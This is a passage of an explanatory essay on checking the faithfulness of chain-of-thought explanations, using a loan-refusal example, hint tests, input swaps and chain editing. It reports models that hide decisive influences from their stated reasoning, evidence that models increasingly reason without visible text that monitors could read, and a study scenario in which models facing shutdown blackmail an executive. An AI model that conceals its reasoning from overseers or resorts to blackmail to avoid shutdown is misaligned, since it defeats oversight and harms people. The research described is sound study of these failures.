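# Checking chain-of-thought explanations against other interpretability methods in high-stakes uses of AI

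## What is a chain-of-thought explanation, and when is it faithful?

A chain of thought is the text that a language model writes before giving its final answer. For example, a model asked for the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 cm and 12 cm may write that it needs the third side, use Pythagoras's theorem to find that this side is 13 cm, and add the three lengths to get 30 cm. Users at first prompted models to write this kind of text by adding an instruction like "think step by step". Developers now train "reasoning models" to write it at length without such an instruction, because writing out intermediate work improves models' answers to hard problems in mathematics and coding.

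The text also looks like an explanation. It goes from the question to the answer in ordinary language and gives reasons, so a doctor or a loan officer can easily assume it describes why the model gave that answer. Whether it does depends on how the model produced the answer, which readers cannot determine from the text alone.

In an invented example, a bank asks a language model to decide on a loan application. The model refuses the loan, citing a high debt ratio (the share of monthly income that goes on repaying debts) and short employment (eight months in the current job). Both facts are true and are ordinary grounds for refusing credit. The form also contained the applicant's postcode, which the model's reasoning never mentions but which may have driven the answer. In many cities a postcode is a fairly good indicator of wealth and ethnicity, so the omission would matter a good deal to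 the applicant and to a regulator. Yet the model could have written the same reasoning whether or not the postcode affected its decision.

### How a model writes its reasoning

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. For each new token, the model passes the prompt and everything it has written so far through a stack of layers. The numbers it computes at each layer and position are its activations. The model then outputs a probability for every possible next token, and the software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again.

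Nearly all current models use a design called the Transformer. Within a single pass through a Transformer, information moves up from layer to layer and forward from earlier words to later ones, but never from a late layer back down to an early one. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a position paper by researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, points out that a result from the late layers can reach the early ones only after the model has written it as text. The chain of thought therefore serves as working memory. For example, after the model has written "the third side is 13 cm", every later step can use that length.

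In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) measure how much step-by-step computation a model can do between one written token and the next. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest sequence of simple operations, such as adding or multiplying two numbers, that a network needs between two points a human can read, where each operation depends on the one before. For the largest model in Google's Gemma 3 family, they calculate an upper bound of 11,322 + 20 log₂ T, where T is the number of tokens in the text. This comes to 11,662 at the model's maximum length, and doubling the text adds only 20 steps. Step-by-step work that needs more steps than the bound allows has to pass through the text.

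The same figure is also an upper bound on how much computation a model can do without writing it down. Models may use far less, but thousands of successive operations could fit between two neighbouring words, with many more running in parallel. Any token can therefore depend on unwritten computation as well as on the words before it. Korbak and colleagues accordingly claim only that some of the reasoning on a hard task will appear in the chain, and they grant that other relevant reasoning may not. On easier tasks, a model may write out steps merely because it tends to, when it could have answered without them. Giving a yes or no on a short loan form is probably one of the easier tasks. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) notes that recent frontier models can do more without a chain of thought, so the boundary between easier and harder tasks is also moving.

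Experiments suggest that models reach answers partly through the written chain and partly through computation the chain doesn't show. For *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026), researchers trained a small network to predict, from a model's activations at each point in a chain, the coming words, the final answer and how much reasoning remained. The activations mostly supported the next local step rather than a long-range plan, which suggests that models do a fair amount of their reasoning as they write. But *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which, once models could write filler such as rows of dots before answering, they solved problems they had previously failed. The dots contain no reasoning and only give the model more positions at which to compute.

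All this assumes that the chain of thought is written in words. Researchers have proposed models that feed their activations directly back in as the next "thought". Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that if nobody can interpret those activations, such models can carry out far deeper computations without readable steps.

### The raw chain, the summary and the explanation afterwards

People speak of "the model's reasoning" when they may be looking at any of three different texts.

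The raw chain is the sequence of tokens the model wrote before its answer. Some developers provide it. DeepSeek returns it in a field separate from the answer, according to its *Thinking Mode* documentation. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* explains how to pass on the raw chain from the company's open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

Users of the best-known commercial models usually see a summary of the chain of thought, if they see anything. Anthropic's *Thinking* documentation states that what a user sees "is never the raw chain of thought". A different model writes the summary, and recent models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, return no reasoning text by default. OpenAI withholds the raw reasoning tokens but offers a summary on request, according to its *Reasoning models* guide, and Google's *Gemini thinking* page describes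 similar "thought summaries".

The answer can depend on the raw chain, because the model uses its earlier words as input. According to Anthropic, the reasoning model never receives the summary, so the answer cannot depend on it. The summary describes the raw chain, which may itself be an imperfect account of how the model reached its answer. Anthropic states that its summaries preserve the key ideas, and perhaps they do, but a postcode mentioned once in several pages of reasoning might not count as a key idea. If the raw chain left the postcode out, even an accurate summary would omit it.

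An explanation requested after the answer is even further removed from how the model reached that answer. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) reproduces prompts for both summaries and explanations. The summary prompt contains the reasoning trace and a request to shorten it, whereas the explanation prompt contains only the question, the predicted answer, and a request to explain why that answer "is correct". The resulting explanation is an argument for the answer and need not have anything to do with how a model reached it.

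A model may be hardly better placed to explain its own earlier answer. In the sample conversation in OpenAI's guide, the system discards the reasoning tokens after each turn, so the chain is gone by the time the user asks the next question. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), a position paper on such self-explanations, argues more generally that a model produces the explanation through the same process as the prediction, without access to information about that process.

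In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, for example, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced the computations inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model. According to a summary by Barez and colleagues, the model added 36 and 59 by combining something like a lookup table ("something near 36" plus "something near 60") with features that calculate. When the researchers asked how it had found the answer, it described adding digit by digit and carrying.

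### Faithful, plausible, correct and complete

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) supplies the standard terms. An explanation is plausible to the extent that it convinces people, and faithful to the extent that it reflects the model's true reasoning process. Barez and colleagues give a more precise definition for chains of thought, in which a faithful explanation names every factor that causally affected the output and accurately describes how those factors worked together to produce it. Correctness refers to whether the answer matches the facts. An explanation is complete if it leaves out no factor that mattered.

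An explanation can easily have some of these properties without the others. Barez and colleagues imagine a model that reaches the right diagnosis by copying the answer from similar cases in its training data, then explains the diagnosis with textbook medicine. The answer is correct, and the explanation is plausible and even useful to a doctor checking the diagnosis, but it is not faithful. In the addition example, a faithful account of how the model added 36 and 59 would have to mention a rough lookup, which many readers would find less convincing than the story about carrying.

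The loan example also illustrates the remaining cases. Suppose the model mistakes the bank's 40 per cent limit on the debt ratio for 30 per cent, states the 30 per cent limit in its explanation, and refuses the loan for that reason alone. The explanation is faithful, but the decision is a mistake. Now suppose the explanation lists debt, employment and postcode, the only factors that mattered, but says the postcode helped the applicant when it counted against them. That explanation is complete but unfaithful. If it instead describes the effects of debt and employment accurately but omits a postcode that also mattered, it is true but incomplete. Under the strict definition it is also unfaithful, although it is a much better guide to the decision than an invented story would be.

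Readers are badly placed to notice any of this. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human judgement should not be used to measure faithfulness, because people who understood the model well enough to judge an explanation would not need one. They also reject scoring explanations against the right answers, since a wrong decision needs explaining as much as a right one. Showing that people work better with the explanations does not establish faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the answers with highlighted words and would make better decisions, but they could not tell from the highlights what the system relied on.

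Their example of the danger is a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with a convincing explanation that does not describe how the model made the prediction. Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju (2024), in *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility*, warn that the demand for user-friendly interfaces pushes developers to make explanations plausible, possibly when that makes them less faithful.

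### Four conditions for a faithful chain

Barez and colleagues break faithfulness into four conditions.

*Causal relevance* requires each step in the chain to affect the model's answer. If a researcher replaces a step with its negation and the answer stays the same, that step is not causally relevant. In the loan case, the researcher would change "the debt ratio is too high" to "the debt ratio is acceptable" and check whether the model still refuses the loan.

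*Causal dependence* requires the conclusion to come from the stated reasoning and not from something that reasoning hides. Barez and colleagues return to the triangle example and add the false hint "5 cm + 12 cm + 13 cm = 32 cm" to the prompt. A model may work through Pythagoras's theorem as before, then give the hint's 32 in its last line without mentioning where it came from. Relevance can fail even when dependence holds. In another of their examples, a model miscalculates the longest side as 16 cm, but a few lines later it uses 13 cm in the sum without comment. The written 16 had no effect on the total, but they argue that the step of finding that side still helped to support the conclusion.

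*Completeness* requires the chain to include every critical causal factor. The bank's explanation fails this requirement if the postcode mattered, and the omission is hard to spot because the text gives no sign of it.

*Soundness* means that the reasoning meets the proper standards, whether of logic, arithmetic or law. Barez and colleagues write that soundness is "not a strict requirement", since a model can itself reason badly, but they then call all four conditions "jointly necessary". Revisions to the paper may explain this tension. In the version they circulated in July 2025, a faithful explanation had to be "procedurally correct" as well as accurate about the decision process. In the November 2026 version, they dropped this phrase from the definition but kept soundness on the list. It seems better to treat soundness as a virtue separate from faithfulness. If a chain of thought reads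 "people from this postcode often default, so refuse", and the model did refuse for that reason, the explanation's faithfulness is what allows an auditor to find the bad and perhaps unlawful reasoning.

A faithful chain of thought doesn't have to record every multiplication. Barez and colleagues ask for a correct causal abstraction, meaning a simpler description whose parts have the same cause-and-effect relations as the underlying computation. They draw on the philosopher Will Fleisher, who argues that an idealised model can be enough for real understanding. Jacovi and Goldberg had already reached a similar position. They argue that any explanation is an approximation and loses information, so a determined critic will always find some input on which it goes wrong, and every explanation will fail a pass-or-fail standard. They propose measuring degrees of faithfulness instead, for a particular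 model and task, a group of similar inputs, or a single input.

Only the last of these is much use to the refused applicant. A bank might know that its model's explanations are faithful nine times out of ten and still not know whether this one is. There is also no agreed point at which a simplification becomes an omission. An explanation can leave out how the model splits numbers into tokens without harming the applicant, though an engineer might miss that detail, but omitting the postcode is harmful if a different one would have reversed the decision.

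These conditions concern cause and effect, so careful reading alone can't test them. A behavioural test involves changing the input or the written reasoning and observing the output, for instance by submitting the same application with a different postcode. An internal method involves reading or altering the model's activations or its gradients (measures of how sensitive the output is to each internal number), so it requires access to the model itself. Triangulation means checking one claim, such as "the postcode did not affect the decision", with several methods that are likely to err in different ways.

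## Why is reading the stated reasoning not enough?

Readers can't tell from a chain of thought what it leaves out, so researchers run experiments where they already know what changed the model's answer, then check whether the chain of thought mentions it.

### Planted hints

In a hint test, a researcher asks a model a multiple-choice question, then asks it again with a clue in the prompt that points to a different answer, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is C. If the model switches to C, the clue almost certainly caused the switch, because nothing else in the prompt changed, although a model whose answers vary from run to run will occasionally pick C by chance. The researcher keeps only the cases where the model switched and checks whether the chain of thought mentions the clue. Another language model often does this checking, because a search for the word "professor"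 would also count chains that mention the professor in passing.

*Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin and colleagues, 2023) describes an early test of this kind on GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0, both now long out of date. Turpin and colleagues reordered the options in the prompt so that the correct choice was always in the same position, such as B. According to Barez and colleagues, the models often picked the option that this pattern favoured, and their accuracy fell by as much as 36 per cent. Their chains of thought never mentioned the order of the options. When the pattern led a model to a wrong answer, it gave detailed reasons for that answer.

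Models trained to reason at length do better, but not well enough to rely on. Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, put hints into the prompts of two such models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint about 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39 per cent.

The 25 per cent is a share of the cases in which a hint changed Claude's answer, and most real prompts contain no such hint, so it does not mean that three-quarters of all Claude's explanations were unfaithful. It gives the chance that the chain will mention a decisive influence when there is one, which determines how much a reader can learn from a chain that mentions no such influence. Suppose that an applicant's postcode decides one in ten of a bank's refusals, and that the model mentions the postcode in a quarter of those cases and in no others. Out of 1,000 refusals, the postcode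 decides 100, and the chain mentions it in 25. That leaves 975 chains with no mention of a postcode, and the postcode decided the refusal in 75 of them, or 7.7 per cent. An auditor who reads a chain and finds no postcode in it has therefore reduced the probability of a postcode decision only from 10 per cent to 7.7 per cent.

The rates also vary with the design of the test. Barez and colleagues report that Chua and Evans, in a 2025 study, found DeepSeek-R1 mentioning hints 59 per cent of the time, 20 points more than Chen and colleagues found for the same model. Differences in the hints and in how the chains were scored could explain the gap. Chua and Evans also found that DeepSeek-V3, a model without the long reasoning training, mentioned hints only 7 per cent of the time, so the training seems to help. All these models date from early 2025 or before, and a bank choosing a model today probably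 wouldn't choose any of them.

Even a high rate of mentioning planted hints would not show that a model's stated reasoning is faithful. Barez and colleagues point out that a model can mention the hint while the other steps in its chain have no effect on its answer, or while it omits another factor that nobody planted. For example, a model that always mentioned the professor's hint might still never mention that the postcode influenced its answer.

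### Contradictions without a planted hint

Planted hints are artificial, and models may behave differently on ordinary questions. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) therefore used pairs of ordinary questions of the form "Is X bigger than Y?" and "Is Y bigger than X?". Unless X and Y are the same size, one answer must be yes and the other no. If a model answers yes to both and gives a plausible argument each time, something other than those arguments probably determined its answers, perhaps a bias towards "yes".

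Such contradictions appeared in up to 13 per cent of pairs for models then in commercial use. The rate was 0.37 per cent for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.04 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning switched on.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet left a decisive hint out of its stated reasoning three times in four, yet almost never contradicted itself on reversed questions. These results are compatible because the hint test counts only cases where the researchers' hint changed the answer, while the reversed-question test counts every pair, most of which may have involved no hidden influence.

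Reversing the question also exposes only influences that depend on how the question is worded. Suppose the bank asks its model whether applicant A is a worse risk than applicant B, then whether B is a worse risk than A. If the model counts B's postcode against B both times without mentioning it in either chain of thought, its answers will still be consistent. The very low rates for the reasoning models are therefore encouraging about unfaithfulness that depends on wording, but have little bearing on this kind.

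Barez and colleagues sort the known failures by what it takes to detect them, and a careful reader can catch only some. A reader can see the unexplained switch from 16 cm to 13 cm in the triangle example. Arcuschin and colleagues found that on hard competition mathematics, models occasionally made nonsensical leaps and still reached the right solution, and a mathematician could spot those too. An undisclosed hint may leave no trace in the text, so a researcher has to change the input and see whether the answer changes. When the model takes an internal shortcut, like the rough lookup in the addition example, the chain of thought can be coherent throughout, and Barez and colleagues think only internal methods will reveal the shortcut.

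They also distinguish how much each failure damages the explanation. They call a chain that conceals the influence of a hint "actively misleading" because it describes a decision process the model did not use. A chain that omits an internal shortcut is, in their words, "lossy, not false", and can still be useful once someone has validated it.

### Incomplete or unfaithful?

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that hint tests count incomplete explanations as inaccurate ones. A Transformer does many things in parallel. Barez and colleagues themselves say that a model asked for 24 ÷ 3 may recall a memorised fact, recognise the multiplication table for 8 and compute the division, all at once. A chain of thought is a single line of text, so any readable account has to leave most of this out. On this view, a chain that omits the hint is incomplete,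 but it may still accurately describe the rest of the reasoning.

To test the idea, Zaman and Srivastava ran hint tests on three small open-weight models, Llama-3-8B, Llama-3.2-3B and gemma-3-4b, using three sets of general-knowledge and science questions. They used three hints: the Stanford professor's opinion, the answer in a line of metadata, and black squares marking the correct options in the worked examples and the suggested option in the question itself. They first reproduced the usual result. When a model switched its answer, its chain of thought failed to mention the hint at least 80 per cent of the time in every combination of model, question set and hint, and nearly all the time with the metadata and the squares.

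They then ran other tests on the chains that had failed the hint test. In one, they trained the model to forget a single written step and checked whether its answer changed. For Llama-3.2-3B, at least half of the chains they could examine contained a step that changed the answer when forgotten, for every hint and question set. The shares were consistently lower for gemma-3-4b. A chain can therefore fail the hint test and still contain reasoning connected to the answer, at least in some models.

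Their next argument concerns room. If a model omits the hint because it can't fit everything in, they reason, it should mention the hint more often when it has more opportunity. They measure this with faithful@k, the probability that at least one of k chains mentions the hint:

faithful@k = the average over questions of 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here n is the number of sampled chains that led to the hinted answer, c is the number of those that mention the hint, and C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the probability that k chains drawn at random all omit the hint. Zaman and Srivastava sampled 128 chains per question and varied k from 1 to 16. They predicted that the measure would rise with k if the chains were merely incomplete and stay flat if they were unfaithful.

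With the professor hint, gemma-3-4b reached nearly 90 per cent at k = 16, while the two Llama models rose more slowly and stayed below 50 per cent. With the metadata and black-square hints, more attempts made almost no difference for any model. Zaman and Srivastava accept that in these two settings the models fail to mention the hint however much computation they get.

The 90 per cent is less impressive than it looks, because drawing 16 chains raises the score of any model that sometimes mentions the hint. If 100 sampled chains led to the hinted answer and 10 of them mentioned the hint, faithful@1 would be 10 per cent, but faithful@16 would be 84 per cent, because 16 draws are likely to include one of the 10. A model that mentioned the hint in about one chain in eight would come close to gemma's score. The result shows that gemma-3-4b can put the professor's influence into words, but not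 that lack of room caused the omissions, since the 16 chains are separate attempts and none is longer than before. The score is also less relevant to an applicant whom the bank refuses, who gets only one explanation.

Zaman and Srivastava's last argument seems stronger. Critics of chains of thought often call them rationalisations, written after the hint has already fixed the answer. If so, the chain itself should have no influence. Zaman and Srivastava separate two routes by which a hint could raise the probability of the hinted answer. For the direct route, they give the model the question with the hint but keep the chain it wrote without the hint. For the indirect route, they give it the original question, with no hint, together with the chain it wrote when the hint was present. If p(question, chain) is the probability of the hinted answer, then:

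direct effect = average of p(hinted question, old chain) − p(original question, old chain)

indirect effect = average of p(original question, new chain) − p(original question, old chain)

For the professor hint, the indirect effect was clearly different from zero in all three models and on all three question sets, even though the new chains never mentioned the professor. The direct effect was generally larger for the metadata, which gives the answer outright, while the indirect effect was larger for the subtler black squares. In these models, the chain therefore carried part of the hint's influence to the answer.

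This is a good reply to the claim that chains don't affect decisions, but it offers little reassurance to someone reading one. Suppose the applicant's postcode leads the bank's model to write more harshly about eight months in a job, and those harsh sentences lead it to refuse the application. Every sentence in the chain may have affected the decision, but the applicant still wouldn't learn from reading the chain that the postcode led to the refusal.

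Barez and colleagues acknowledge that hint tests can overstate unfaithfulness, but reply that any notable degree of it "remains a dangerous risk". That reply leaves most of the evidence unaddressed. The design of the test gives a fuller answer. Nobody would expect a chain to list every influence, but a hint test counts only cases in which the hint changed the answer, so the omitted influence is always decisive. Whether the chain is called incomplete or unfaithful makes little difference to the person it affects. Zaman and Srivastava are right, though, that omitting a hint doesn't prove the rest of the chain is false. Because of the cost, they tested no large models and no reasoning models. They expect their findings to carry over, but these experiments can't establish that.

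### Hard tasks and unwritten reasoning

Another defence of reading the chain is that a model can do only a limited amount of sequential work between written tokens. When a task requires more than that, the chain is part of the computation, so it would be odd to call it an explanation made up afterwards. Barez and colleagues present this as one alternative to their own view and largely accept it. They conclude that researchers should judge faithfulness task by task instead of assuming that it is always absent.

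The argument best suits people who read chains of thought to catch misbehaviour. Korbak and colleagues recommend such monitoring but call it imperfect, and OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* describes it as potentially far more effective than watching only a model's actions and outputs. A monitor needs only some sign of bad intent to appear in the text, whereas a refused applicant needs the chain to contain every factor that decided the case, which the difficulty of a task does not guarantee. A model may have to write out a long analysis of a company's accounts to decide on a loan, and the owner's postcode could still influence that analysis at several points without appearing in it.

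It is also unclear how much of the benefit of a chain of thought comes from the meaning of its words. Barez and colleagues cite experiments in which models trained on random or corrupted intermediate steps performed about as well as models trained on correct ones. Nobody has a list of the tasks for which the chain is necessary. Making one would mean running causal tests on many chains for each task, which Barez and colleagues expect to require a lot of resources.

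In late 2026, several groups reported that models need a chain of thought for a shrinking range of tasks. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, a report from the UK's AI Security Institute, find that many of the properties that make models possible to oversee are weakening, some faster than they had expected. In one test, the institute measured how hard a mathematics problem a model can solve without writing any working. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems estimated to take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with a limit of about 6 minutes for the models the institute had tested before.

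Other sources describe Astra similarly. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) quotes an assessment that the set of tasks Astra can complete without any chain of thought "is greatly expanded". When Astra came out in September, Constantin (2026) reported in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that safety researchers thought it did less of its reasoning in visible text.

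Ordinary progress seems to be part of the cause. The OpenAI study *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Pachocki and colleagues, 2026) examined how each stage of a model's development affects its ability to reason without a written chain of thought. Lower perplexity in the base model, which has learned to predict large amounts of text but has had no further training, was one thing that improved this ability. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next token, so developers try to lower it in every new generation. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, a forum post by draganover (2026), collects further evidence that perplexity and the ability to reason without a chain are strongly correlated. If the relation holds, developers will reduce models' need for written reasoning by making better models, even if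 they don't intend to.

Wang, Pachocki and colleagues found that some architecture changes have the same effect. One design that worries researchers is the looped Transformer, which runs the same layers several times before producing the next token. Each extra pass adds sequential steps that the model doesn't have to write down. News reports say that Astra uses this design, though OpenAI has not categorically confirmed it. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) tests whether more loops make the chain of thought less useful for monitoring. Only one family of open models let the researchers vary the number of loops, so the results may not apply widely.

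An experienced loan officer can probably judge a short application in a few minutes. If results on competition mathematics are any guide, a decision of that size is now well within what the strongest models can do without writing out their reasoning, so a bank cannot trust the chain on the grounds that the task is too hard to do without one. Those results are only a rough guide to lending or medicine, though, and a model that could solve a problem without a chain may still rely on one when it writes it.

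### How many researchers rely on the chain?

These problems would matter less if everyone already distrusted chains of thought, so Barez and colleagues checked how 1,000 papers on the subject treated them. They chose the most recent papers they could find from between April 2024 and June 2025 that were at least eight pages long. They then used GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to rate each paper on a five-level scale based on extracts. The lowest levels were for papers that made no claim about interpretability or used the word only for rhetorical effect. The two highest were for papers that depended on the chain being a true account of the model's computation, for instance to diagnose errors or to argue that a system was safe to deploy because its reasoning was visible.

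GPT-4o put 21.7 per cent of the papers in the top two levels, 18.6 per cent for their methods and 3.1 per cent for claims about safety or deployment. Another 15.2 per cent presented chains of thought to people as explanations but did not depend on them for their main results. The share in the top two levels did not decline over the period, although researchers published evidence of unfaithfulness throughout.

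The share was higher in medicine (14 of 35 papers) and in work on autonomous robots (14 of 37). In law and finance it was 3 of 13. Some of the medical systems read a scan, predict a disease and then write a rationale based on clinical guidelines, which their developers offered as evidence of transparency. These groups are small, but Barez and colleagues checked them more thoroughly than the other papers, with additional automated and manual verification.

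The share of papers that explicitly present chains of thought as explanations could be well below the overall figure of 21.7 per cent, unless GPT-4o also missed many such papers. One of the researchers classified 100 randomly chosen papers by hand without seeing GPT-4o's labels, and the two agreed to within one level on 80 of them. But the researcher disagreed with GPT-4o on 10 papers it had placed in the top two levels, and put nine of them in the lowest. If the sample resembled the full set, GPT-4o placed about 22 of the 100 papers in the top two levels, so the researcher rejected nearly half of those. Most of the disputed papers used chains of thought in their methods, for example as a training signal, without openly claiming that the chains explained anything.

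Barez and colleagues also ran the survey in the opposite direction, starting from 276 papers that made interpretability a central goal. Of these, 20 used the chain of thought as the explanation, 81 used it as a component of their method, and 165 did not use it. Most interpretability specialists therefore seem to rely on other methods, but a substantial minority build on the chain of thought.

### Is faithfulness too much to ask?

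Some researchers think the critics are holding models to the wrong standard, since an unfaithful explanation can still be useful. For example, a model might diagnose a patient by resemblance to past cases but give a textbook explanation that still helps the doctor. Barez and colleagues accept this, but they worry that unfaithful explanations will encourage too much trust and can hide systematic errors that only examining the actual computation would reveal. The model in this example will fail on unusual patients, and its textbook explanations would not warn the doctor.

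People also often give plausible but inaccurate accounts of why they made a choice, as the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson showed in 1977 in work that Barez and colleagues cite. One could therefore object that a model's internals need no inspection, since we accept a loan officer's explanation without a brain scan. Barez and colleagues reply that institutions can check a professional's account against documents and other direct evidence, whereas people often use chains of thought with no such check. They add that training can teach a model, deliberately or by accident, to keep an objective out of its text. Finally, it would be wrong to inspect a person's thoughts at will, but this objection does not apply to a model's activations. The first reason is the most persuasive because it applies to the loan officer too. A bank that suspected an officer of refusing people by postcode would examine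 the officer's past decisions as well as asking for reasons.

The evidence is mixed on whether the problem will fade as models improve, as some expect. Barez and colleagues cite one study in which larger models gave more faithful explanations of answers to everyday questions, and another in which larger models' reasoning was less faithful. Researchers have also tried to train models to be faithful by penalising inconsistent explanations, but this has only partly worked. On complex problems, the models often went back to plausible explanations that had not caused the answer. Better internal methods may eventually help, but current ones need a lot of computation, and even experts can find their results hard to interpret.

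Barez and colleagues consider chains of thought valuable for communication and monitoring, but they say researchers and practitioners should stop treating a chain as sufficient evidence of how a model reached its answer. They recommend rigorously testing whether the chain is faithful and publishing the results alongside any claim that it explains the model. They argue that in critical fields, a chain used as an explanation should always come with such tests. They do not specify which tests a particular use requires or how good the results would have to be.

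## How can stated reasoning be checked without access to the internals?

Hospitals, banks and auditors can usually send a model an input and read its output, but they can't see its activations. With this access, they can change one entry on a patient's record or a loan form and see whether the answer changes. Other behavioural tests also need the raw chain of thought and a way to make the model continue from an edited copy of it. Anyone running an open-weight model can run these tests, but a bank that receives only a summary of the chain cannot.

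### Changing one fact in the input

In the simplest test, a researcher changes one fact, keeps everything else the same, and measures how often the answer changes. If the answer changes and the explanation didn't give that fact as a reason, the explanation probably left out something that mattered. If the answer stays the same, the fact probably didn't decide this case, though it may decide others. Hint tests work the same way, except that the researcher adds the fact.

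In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.2 whether a car should drive on and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to drive on, explaining that the numbers were equal and that it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. When they swapped the genders, it chose to swerve and kill the men. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly.

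Changing a single fact can create a case that would never occur. On a loan form, for example, a new postcode may no longer match the street address, and the model may react to the mismatch. Mayne and colleagues found that one earlier method of altering inputs produced medically inconsistent breast cancer cases. They avoided this problem by comparing real records that differed in at most two fields, although when two fields differ it is harder to tell which one mattered.

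Other entries can also carry the same information as the postcode. If the rent and the employer's address still suggest a poor district, a model may treat the applicant the same way after the postcode is changed. An unchanged decision therefore shows that the postcode field made no difference, but not that the applicant's neighbourhood played no part.

### The loan example in numbers

Suppose the bank reruns 200 applications with only the postcode changed, and 46 decisions flip. The original explanation gave the postcode as a reason in 5 of those cases. These results alone do not establish that the postcode decided all 46 cases, or that the other 41 explanations left out a deciding factor.

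But the software picks each token partly at random, so a model can reach different decisions on identical forms. If it refuses a borderline application nine times in ten, two runs will differ 18 per cent of the time. The bank therefore also reruns the same 200 applications unchanged, and 12 decisions flip.

postcode changed: 46 / 200 = 23 per cent

nothing changed: 12 / 200 = 6 per cent

difference: 34 / 200 = 17 per cent

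The best estimate is that the new postcode changed about 34 decisions and chance accounts for the other 12. Treating the two sets of reruns as separate samples gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 10 to 24 percentage points for the difference, so chance alone is a poor explanation. Without the unchanged rerun, the bank could not have ruled out chance as the cause of all 46 flips.

The explanations also did badly. Even if all 12 chance flips were among the 41 cases that didn't mention the postcode, the explanations for 29 of about 34 postcode-driven changes, or 85 per cent, left it out. An auditor should also count how often the explanations cite the postcode in the 154 cases that did not flip. If they cite it equally often there, a mention is no evidence that the postcode mattered. For this reason, Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought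 Faithfulness*, score a chain on whether it reports a planted clue's influence when the clue changed the answer and whether it avoids claiming any influence when the clue didn't.

The bank still can't say which 34 applicants the postcode affected. To check one applicant, it would have to run both versions of that person's form many times. If the model refused 18 times out of 20 with the real postcode and 5 times out of 20 with the other, the applicant would have good evidence that the postcode affected the decision. The 46 flips also don't show which neighbourhoods the model favours, since some may be approvals that became refusals and others refusals that became approvals. Other postcodes might have larger or smaller effects. The test doesn't settle whether the effect amounts to unlawful discrimination.

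Even if the result had been a pass, with 12 decisions flipping in each set, the postcode could still have been changing nearly 5 per cent of decisions without the test detecting it.

The bank could remove most of the randomness by making the software always choose the most probable token, but Zaman and Srivastava call this unrealistic, and the bank would be testing a different system from the one its customers use. A trivial edit might also tip a close decision, so a useful control is to change something that should not matter, such as the application's reference number.

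### Editing the written reasoning

Input swaps test whether an explanation omits something, but not whether the reasons it gives had any effect. To test that, researchers edit the chain of thought and let the model finish. *Lie to Me* (2026) recounts that in 2023, Lanham and colleagues truncated, paraphrased and added mistakes to the chains of thought of Claude models. Others have since deleted or negated individual steps.

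Researchers can test stated reasoning by editing it and measuring how often the final answer changes. If a step mattered, then deleting it, negating it or adding a mistake to it should often change the answer. If the model gives the same answer after two steps as after ten, the last eight made no difference to the answer. Paraphrasing the reasoning should leave the answer the same, because the meaning hasn't changed. If the answer does change, the model is responding to something in the wording that a reader would think unimportant.

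But an unchanged answer is hard to interpret. Barez and colleagues describe a chain of thought explaining that the square root of 144 is 12. When Lanham and colleagues deleted the step "144 = 12 × 12", the model still answered 12. It may have memorised the answer or switched to another internal route once the step was gone. The test shows that the model could reach the answer without the step, but not that it made no use of the step the first time.

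Different edits can also lead to different conclusions about the same chains. Zaman and Srivastava took chains that had failed a hint test and replaced the whole text with three dots. With the professor hint, this changed the answer in roughly 20 to 40 per cent of cases for Llama-3.2-3B, and mostly in under 20 per cent for the other two models. A larger share of Llama-3.2-3B's chains passed when the researchers made the model forget single steps.

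The most serious problem with editing a chain of thought is that the result may be text the model would never write. Barez and colleagues warn that unfamiliar text may make a model behave unpredictably, whether or not the edited step mattered. They call it an open challenge to tell whether a change in behavior comes from the unfamiliar text or from the role the step played in the reasoning.

*Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) measured how inserting sentences into a model's chain of thought affects its behavior. In the paper's fictional scenario, a model handling a company's email learns that an executive plans to shut it down and is having an affair. The models tested sometimes resorted to blackmail. The researchers inserted sentences that might discourage this, such as expressions of doubt or ethical concern. The insertions had little effect on how often the models blackmailed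 the executive, whether they were handwritten, taken from other models, or taken from the same model in another context.

They then had each model generate many possible next sentences at the same point and kept those with the desired meaning. These sentences had much larger effects than the handwritten ones, and some eliminated blackmail. The models also reacted to them more often. In the blackmail scenario, 11.4 per cent of them had no visible effect on the text that followed, compared with 24.5 per cent of the handwritten sentences. If an auditor's edit makes no difference, the model may have ignored the sentence because it didn't fit.

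### Resampling the chain from a given step

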